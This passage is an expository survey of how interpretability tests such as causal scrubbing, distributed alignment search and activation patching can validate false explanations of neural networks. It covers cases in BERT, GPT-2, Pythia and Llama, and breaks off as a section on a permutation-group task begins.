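In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers and must answer true or false. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second number is, and D checks whether at least one of the two is. The third number and another component, C, are assumed to be unimportant.

The right answer is "true" for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). A's activations on the two inputs should be interchangeable because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. D's activations should be interchangeable too, because each input has at least one number greater than 3. B's activations need not be, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

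The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose it is scoring the model on (5, 6, 7).

1. The output depends on D, so the algorithm draws a random input on which D should have the same value, say (8, 0, 4).
2. D depends on A and B. For A, the algorithm draws an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on the check of the first number, such as (9, 2, 5). For B, it draws one that matches on the check of the second number, such as (1, 3, 6).
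3. A needs only its first number, so it receives the 9 along with second and third numbers from an unrelated input. B likewise receives the 3 along with unrelated numbers.
4. C is unimportant, so it runs on any input in the dataset.

D now combines A's result for 9 with B's result for 3. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "true", although neither number came from (5, 6, 7). The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss. A hypothesis passes if this average is close to the unmodified model's average loss.

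To make all these swaps at once, the algorithm treats the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. One of Redwood Research's hypotheses combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, so the full method is impractical for complicated hypotheses.

### Why resample?

Redwood Research considered a component unimportant if its activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour, even if the model would fail without it. It therefore replaced the component's activations with ones from random inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. An activation from a random input is normal for the component but has no connection to the right answer.

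One of its examples is a model that relies on modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 is inactive. Setting M2's activation to zero activates M3, so performance barely changes and M2 looks unimportant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input keeps M2 active but gives the model misleading information, so performance drops.

Each resampled activation is normal by itself, but a scrubbed run can combine activations from dozens of inputs that would never occur together. Causal scrubbing is therefore vulnerable to the context distortion that Geng and colleagues found in ordinary circuit tests. Some of the drop in performance may come from the unusual combination rather than from an error in the hypothesis.

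### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. The researchers had already studied the model and tested three claims about it:

- **Claim 1:** Three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens.
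- **Claim 2:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis and from head 0.0, which calculates the proportion of opening parentheses.
- **Claim 3:** Head 2.1 combines separate checks made at every position in the string.

They measured the result as

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss),

where the shuffled loss is the model's loss after randomly reassigning the right answers.

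| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. Redwood Research concluded that its account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways.

The 72% is high because the shuffled loss, 4.30, is so bad. The scrubbed model's loss of 1.22 was still worse than the 0.57 a program would get by ignoring the string and always giving it a 26% chance of being balanced, the true proportion. However, the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high partly because it was very confident when it was wrong.

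### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the other application, which tested a familiar account of how models continue repeated text. The model had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and it split "Dursley" into the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has already appeared and the text has again reached "urs". On this account, a previous-token head in the first layer has marked the earlier "ley" as following "urs". An induction head in the second layer uses that mark to find "ley" and copies it to the output.

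On this account, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value (the content that the head copies) only on the token at that position. To set a baseline, the researchers gave the induction heads an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below show how much of that increase each hypothesis avoided.

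| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed in the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Return to the three-token version, but treat three heads in the query as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

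Using three tokens lets the induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens match, as both " D" and "urs" do in the example. The last change concerns heads that attend to every copy of the current token. These heads are in the first layer, where all the copies have identical inputs, so attending to several has the same effect as attending to one.

The researchers preferred the final version to the one that scored 91% because it made more specific claims. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important permits no real swaps and always scores 100%, so a score means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out.

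The textbook account was nearly right about the value but seriously incomplete about the query. Its 35% figure shows that the paths it names provide only a minority of the induction heads' benefit in this model, not that the simple mechanism is absent. Some of the researchers behind the original account guessed roughly the right figure before they saw it.

Even the 86% figure is evidence only about where information travels. Every node of the interpretation passed on its whole input, so these experiments did not test what the heads compute from their inputs.

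### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later scrubbed it in the same way. With the circuit's paths and all the MLPs left intact, GPT-2 small kept 50% of its logit difference. It kept 22% in a stricter experiment that preserved only direct connections between heads in the circuit. The published faithfulness score was 87%.

Variengien attributed the gap to resampling doing more damage here than averaging, and to scrubbing specifying paths where the original test specified components. In the original test, a head could receive information along paths missing from the circuit diagram, as long as the components on those paths belonged to the circuit. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to put the paper's claims in serious doubt.

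The result varied greatly between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment. With 100 sentences, though, the average is uncertain by only about 6 points, so noise does not explain the fall from 87%. A result of 50% could mean that the circuit has the main mechanism right but misses many small contributions, or that it has an important part wrong. Redwood Research's team later also had difficulty interpreting middling scores, and one member proposed judging explanations by whether people could use them, for instance, to construct inputs that fool the model.

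### How a false hypothesis can pass

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, came to describe it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If the hypothesis predicts that certain activation swaps are harmless and they do great damage, something is wrong with it, unless the unusual combination of activations caused the damage. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a false hypothesis can also make true predictions.

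Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. In standard IOI sentences, the repeated name is always the subject of the second clause, so the hypothesis that a component detects the repeated name permits the same swaps as the hypothesis that it detects the subject. The test can separate them only if the dataset includes sentences where the repeated name is not the subject.

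Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of this problem. Redwood Research first assumed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 in the parenthesis model only compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. That hypothesis recovered 88%, so the mistake was not obvious. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the figure to 93%.

Causal scrubbing does not test how a single node computes its output. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a follow-up that tested the method on small artificial programs, gives the example of an interpretation in which one node sorts a list. Quicksort and mergesort give the same output by different steps, so the node would pass whichever one the model used. Researchers can partly control this gap, because a hypothesis that gave the steps of quicksort separate nodes could fail if the model used mergesort.

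Causal scrubbing can fail to show that an explanation leaves out parts of the model that lower performance. Redwood Research's example is the IOI circuit's Negative Name Movers, which are heads that lower a name's logit. A model may need such heads to counteract a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer. On sentences where the rule is right, they only make the model less confident in the correct name.

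Suppose the Name Movers contribute 5 to the logit difference, the Negative Name Movers contribute −2, and some components that nobody has noticed contribute 2, for a total of 5. If a hypothesis mentions only the Name Movers, causal scrubbing replaces the other components' activations with activations from unrelated sentences, whose contributions average out to about zero. The scrubbed model's total is also about 5, so the hypothesis scores about 100% while omitting two of the three contributions.

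Causal scrubbing can reduce a model's error, and this gain can hide damage that scrubbing does elsewhere in the model. Suppose the error is the sum of two stray signals, which are always both +1 or both −1. The error is then +2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. If scrubbing draws the signals from separate inputs, they cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2.

Something similar happened in the parenthesis model. The researchers recovered 77% when they swapped head 2.1's whole input at each position, and 84% when they split that input into parts and drew the parts from different strings. The score rose because the mixing diluted stray signals that a string was unbalanced. The researchers did not accept the improvement as genuine, because the hypothesis behind the 84% also allowed swapping the whole input, which recovered only 77%.

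**Swaps that supply the answer.** Redwood Research invented a game in which a model can either guess a bit it cannot work out or decline to answer and score 0. On easy rounds, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model's best strategy is to guess on easy rounds and decline on hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average.

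A false hypothesis might hold that the model computes the right answer on hard rounds. To scrub a hard round, the algorithm draws another round on which the model should give the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time it draws an easy round on which the model happened to output the bit that is correct for the hard one. The swap gives the model the right answer and raises its average to about 2.6 points. A score ten times too high would look suspicious, but a smaller gain of this kind might not.

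**Errors that cancel across inputs.** *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that should add a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis treats that number as irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Swap of the last number | How often | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
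| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. This is more likely when the model performs poorly, because swaps have more room to improve some answers. The method did better in the follow-up's test of a program that added four digits correctly in a fixed order. Of 24 hypotheses about the order, those equivalent to the truth had no loss, and the loss was higher for hypotheses that were more wrong.

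Comparing the scrubbed output with the model's own output on each input would reveal the cancellation. Redwood Research preferred averages because an explanation of a model's average performance shouldn't have to reproduce any random noise in its outputs. A commenter on the follow-up objected that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may be decisive on another. An average is therefore defensible for explaining why a model does well on particular data, but much less so for predicting what it will do on other data.

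### The limits of the dataset

A swap requires another input with the right property. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. A collection of web pages probably contains only one such text, so the algorithm can replace the activation only with itself, which does not test the hypothesis.

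Continuous quantities raise a similar difficulty, because the method only swaps activations between inputs for which the hypothesised value is exactly equal. If a component tracks a proportion, its activation at 0.50 should be a good substitute for its activation at 0.501, but the method doesn't allow that swap. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps, but had not settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

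### Adding an adversary

To fix this, Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If the hypothesis mentions only the Name Movers, the opponent could add the Negative Name Movers, which would lower the total from 5 to 3 and reveal the omitted contribution. In the parenthesis model, the opponent could require all the parts of head 2.1's input to come from the same string, which would bring the 84% back down to 77%.

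Researchers can also look for the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis permits, instead of averaging over random ones. In the addition example, changing −1 to 1 doubles the error and immediately refutes the hypothesis. But the worst case tells us less about how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

Neither approach can distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset, because hypotheses naming either feature permit the same swaps and leave the opponent nothing to exploit. The opponent may also want to rewrite the model's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis, and Redwood Research had no general method for combining the two.

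### What became of the method

Later methods mostly kept the resampling but dropped the roles assigned to components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC search method, builds on causal scrubbing but considers only whether each path matters. It avoids the full method's extra computation by giving all the unimportant parts activations from the same second input. Miller and colleagues describe another 2023 simplification, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others, that no longer requires an explanation of every node. These methods are easier to use, but they can't test what a component represents.

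*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to averaging. Few researchers have adopted the full procedure, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, alongside interchange interventions.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat causal scrubbing as a set of interchange interventions between inputs that agree on a variable. Ordinary interchange interventions can also swap values that disagree, but scrubbing checks only that permitted swaps leave performance unchanged. This is one reason to expect scrubbing to accept more hypotheses than full causal abstraction, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the more permissive of the two.

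*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals for intervention tests, including causal scrubbing. For a score between 0 and 1, 738 random tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. The paper also gives intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results as they go.

Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, without biasing the average. It weights each result by the swap's intended probability divided by the probability with which they actually chose it. If they make a swap twice as often as intended, each of its results counts half as much. Concentrating on these swaps makes failures easier to find, but the certified figure is still an average, so it would not rule out the cancellation in the addition example.

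In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, which produced much smaller circuits. They validated these circuits by replacing activations outside them with averages rather than by causal scrubbing, but they accepted scrubbing's principle that an explanation must account for how strongly a feature responds as well as when. If a neuron's only role is to detect quotation marks, its activations on any two quotation marks should be interchangeable, even if one is strong and the other weak. To see how much the strengths mattered, they restricted every component to two values and measured the loss.

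They also tested an explanation on inputs outside the original dataset. One circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from its opening brackets over the whole text. This implied that extra text would dilute the signal, and the full model failed on longer lists, as predicted. Scrubbing on the original short lists could not have tested that prediction, because it only rearranges activations from inputs already in the dataset.

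## How can an experiment succeed when the explanation is false?

Researchers often examine only one collection of text, so they may never test a wrong explanation on the inputs that would disprove it. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, tested their explanation of the bracket circuit on longer lists, where its prediction could have failed.

### A label that fits only one dataset

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its standard version turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. A common way to label a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on neuron 221 in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among 164,246 Quora questions, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Among Wikipedia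 passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

To see how general this was, the researchers used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, others were the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all the neurons), and the rest were random sentences. The annotators knew which collection each set came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

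| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% |

The samples are small, but in the first two rows, random mixtures of neurons produced patterns as often as individual neurons did. Nobody would expect a random mixture to stand for one concept, so finding a pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron is a special unit for a concept. The patterns also changed with the text, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

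Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often close neighbours that share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The same direction therefore leads to a different cluster in each collection. Sets of top sentences with a pattern averaged 0.026 on a measure of the extent to which they were near neighbours of one another, compared with 0.010 for sets without a pattern. Some patterns may have come from the annotators, one of whom reported 23 patterns for 40 directions while another reported 40 for 25.

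Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across collections. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For about 1.6% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends found in one collection did not hold in all the others. Testing a label on several collections takes little effort, and it would have revealed the mistake about neuron 221 at once.

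### Distributed alignment search

Bolukbasi and colleagues only observed activations. Interventions are a stronger test, but researchers must first decide what to swap, and swapping single neurons can make a true hypothesis look false. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

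h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network keeps the two inputs separate until the last step. On the inputs 0 and 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. If h₁ stands for the first input, replacing it with its value from a run on 1 and 1, which is 0.60, should change the answer to "true". But the new sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

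The hypothesis is still right. The network has only rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each input is spread over both neurons. If researchers undo the rotation, swap the first number and then rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard way to fit an alignment map, looks for such a rotation automatically, by the same kind of gradual optimization that trains networks. Researchers call a swap of rotated numbers subspace patching, because it replaces only part of a component's activation. When the part is a single direction v of length 1, the result is

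new activation = a + (v·b − v·a)v,

where a is the activation in the run under study, b is the activation in the other run, and v·a measures how far a extends along v.

Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two networks. The first judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal, and it did compute the two comparisons. The second, a language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a part of the activations that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, and every swap came out as predicted. Further analysis showed that this part held the two words separately and not the relation between them, so the perfect score had not been enough to establish what the part represented.

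### A pathway the network does not normally use

DAS searches for any direction that gives the predicted output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can find one the network doesn't use. Their toy network takes a number x and returns it. It computes three intermediate values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ is causally disconnected, since it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The value h₂ is dormant, since it could change the output but is always 0.

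Suppose the network is running on 1 and we patch in activations from a run on 5:

| What we patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The fifth row needs only the plane of h₁ and h₂, where the two runs are at (1, 0) and (5, 0). The gap between them is (4, 0), and the part of it along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding that part to (1, 0) gives (3, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes information about the other input from h₁ and changes the output through h₂. Patching along the diagonal gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, just as patching h₃ does, although neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output in a normal run.

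An MLP layer has many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on what follows. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the IOI task. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They did the same for the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed (above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average) and how often the answer changed.

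| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

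The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself, is removed. Patching the entire MLP slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, where the disconnected part is the part that the three Name Mover Heads do not read. The S-Inhibition Heads also write to this direction, as the IOI explanation says they should, so DAS can find a direction the model uses. Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording.

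Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching along them made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why Peter Hase and others had found that editing a layer can change a fact whether or not the layer seems to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

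### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that such directions exist but call them facts about how networks represent things. Their main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal, but its direction also has a disconnected part because the output depends only on the combination 2h₂ + h₃. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing that part leaves 20% of the effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

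This calculation depends on whether the direction is restored to full length after its disconnected part is removed. Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened direction, whereas Makelov and colleagues' test uses one of full length. Restoring the length brings the output for h₃ back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the result worse. It also restores the diagonal's full effect, because this network's output depends on only one combination, and both directions reduce to it. Without restoring the length, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in the example that introduced the idea. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers receive 768 numbers from the MLP instead of one.

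Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the direction changes only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model could lose half of a tiny preference without changing its answer. That is true in general, but GPT-2's preference here is large. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts it by half matters. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This shows only that some direction can force that answer.

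The two sides agree about what happens when someone patches the MLP but disagree about whether the MLP takes part in the task. The MLP could contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and a patch along one direction would let one of them take effect. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, and that they have no definition of a true explanation to appeal to. They also note that rotating the toy network's hidden numbers would make the diagonal look like the natural direction and h₃ like the odd one. But they think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2, because signals that are individually strong and cancel almost exactly should be rare, whereas by their argument, an illusory direction should appear in any MLP between two communicating components. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random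 numbers. This seems to me the best argument on either side, because it is hard to reconcile with the view that the direction reflects something the MLP learned.

Even if the signals do cancel, the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to choose between the names is still wrong, because the MLP as a whole does not push the answer in the predicted direction. The reply is more convincing as a defence of DAS than of that claim. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-authored the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

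*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the toy network, patching along the other diagonal moves the output from 1 to −3, which exactly offsets the move from 1 to 5. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest must contribute roughly −55%.

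A larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the whole activation does not prove that the direction is illusory, since this also happens with the accepted direction in the residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the way researchers train DAS, which usually rewards a larger effect without limit. On a task about film reviews, a direction found by DAS in the last state before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the whole input did, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the real input, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger effect is not in itself stronger evidence. Patching the whole activation is a useful comparison because it involves no search.

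### Parasite features

The dispute about the MLP is hard to settle partly because the order of the names does matter to the IOI task. *Parasite Features* avoids this difficulty by using DAS to search for variables that the model should not use. In one task, the hypothesis is a rule that no competent model of English follows: a singular subject takes a singular verb if it is a man and a plural verb if it is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

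Two directions are enough to make it appear that a model uses the subject's gender to choose the number of the verb. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, here the subject's gender. A steering direction changes the output, here the number of the verb. Unlike the directions in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, both can be directions that the model uses for other purposes. The model may need gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The link between the two directions is spurious and comes from the alignment map.

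With a general linear map in place of a rotation, a patch has the form

new activation = a + (r·(b − a))w,

where r is the direction the patch reads and w is the direction it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, so a single direction has to do both jobs, like the diagonal in the toy network. A general linear map requires only that r·w = 1.

Suppose the first of two numbers is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. A sentence about a man might then be at (−1, −1) and one about a woman at (1, −1). The patch reads only the first number, so r = (1, 0), and writes to both, so w = (1, 1). When we patch from the woman's sentence into the man's, the first numbers differ by 2, so the result is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) and the verb becomes plural. Patching the other way gives (−1, −3) and the verb stays singular,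 so both swaps follow the absurd rule.

Sutter, Minder and their colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two kinds of input are well separated along the discriminative direction and inputs of the same kind don't vary too much along it. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps apply a rotation, then apply a linear map to two of the resulting numbers.

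These maps found the gender rule in Pythia-1B. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swaps multiplied by about 17 the relative odds of the verb form that the rule called for, while swaps with a plain rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations may not be safe to rely on either. The researchers leave open whether the rotations had found parasites in that model.

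The gender rule would fool nobody, since the unaltered model doesn't follow it. The second task is more worrying because it tests a variable that MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, had proposed as plausible. When adding two-digit numbers, a model might record whether the last digits add up to more than 9, which would mean it needs to carry a one. If it does, patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible maps found a direction in layer 20 that gave strong results.

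Several checks suggest that it was a parasite. The researchers moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional space that the map had found. They did the same for a feature the model does use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. There, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural ones. With the carry, all the ordinary sums lay in a neutral region. The sums differed from each other along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This last check is less decisive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component.

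In the most persuasive check, the team tested false explanations by training maps that used the carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Because the method can also make a carry add 3, the successful swaps that make it add 10 provide little evidence that Llama uses a carry this way. Llama may still compute a carry in some other form, as the researchers acknowledge.

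In another experiment, testing on new words did not expose the false explanation. In sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives should determine whether Llama calls the sentiment positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to use the topic instead, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training, patching in the other topic raised the target label's probability relative to the other label's by a factor of about 37.

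Removing the disconnected part, as Makelov and colleagues did, may not reveal a parasite, since the model may use both directions. Wu and colleagues' defence is also weaker here, because it concerned directions that overlap with what later layers ignore, not links between unrelated features. But the new definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which the researchers admit is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two signs of independence: the features are unrelated in the data, and moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other steers the output. Independence is easy to judge for gender and verbs, but judging it for a plausible variable, such as the carry, takes further experiments.

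*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), as summarized in *Parasite Features*, distinguishes two ways an intervention can push activations outside their normal range. The shift is harmless if it is in directions that nothing reads, and pernicious if it switches on hidden pathways. Parasites are pernicious but may be harder to notice, because the steering direction is active on other inputs and a patched activation can therefore look quite normal.

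### Finding structure in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots of apparent brain activity. The activity disappeared when they corrected for the thousands of comparisons they had made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study. The salmon's counterpart is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing that an explanation could describe.

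In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others showed that a popular method for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision gave similar results for trained and untrained classifiers. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar test on a single component when they used random weights in an MLP. Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained models and found that non-linear maps could fit an IOI algorithm to them.

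Sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of labelled features, have a similar problem. Researchers often score the labels automatically. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they share, and the score measures how well that description predicts which other passages activate the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that these scores do not separate features of trained transformers from features of randomly initialised ones. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title more cautiously attributes the result to the scores.

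A defender of sparse autoencoders can answer that a random transformer, unlike a dead fish, responds to its input even though it has learned nothing. "Paris" and "Rome" produce different activations, and similar texts tend to produce similar ones. A random network may therefore really contain a feature that responds to "Paris", and the feature's label may be accurate. This answer is fair if the label is meant only to describe when the feature is active. But it doesn't justify taking a good score as evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

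So if a method scores the same on trained and random networks, the score isn't evidence for anything that only a trained network could have, though the method's explanations of the trained network may still be true. If the method scores much higher on the trained network, the architecture and the text alone can't have produced the result. Comparison with a baseline can support a method in this way, as when Mahale's circuits agreed with one another more often than random circuits did.

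What a comparison can show also depends on what is randomised. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept BERT's trained weights and randomised the direction. Their comparison is evidence against treating single neurons as special, but it does not show whether BERT had learned the clusters of similar sentences. Makelov and colleagues randomised one layer of a trained model, which isolates that layer's contribution.

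A better statistical test would not remove every false explanation. The neuroscientists could eliminate the false signs of brain activity in the dead salmon by correcting for multiple comparisons, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because a network's activations often fit more than one explanation. The paper recommends treating explanations as statistical and causal inferences, and describes the salmon test as a diagnostic for only some interpretability illusions.

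The random-network baseline would probably miss parasite features. The gender rule relies on a direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and Pythia has a reliable one because it learned English. A random network may have nothing comparable, so the method could pass the baseline by failing on that network and still find a false rule in the trained model. For this kind of error, the more useful control is to keep the trained network and change the hypothesis, as the researchers did when they asked whether a carry could add 3.

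## What happens when researchers explain the same network differently?

Researchers who want to compare an explanation with a rival usually have to invent the rival, such as the carry that adds 3. But in 2023, two teams studied the same kind of small network on the same task and published different explanations of the algorithm it uses.

### The task

There are six ways to rearrange three cards in a row, including leaving them alone. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six, and each rearrangement can be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group, and this one is S₃. They call combining two elements multiplication, and write xy for "y, then x". The order can matter. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, but making the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

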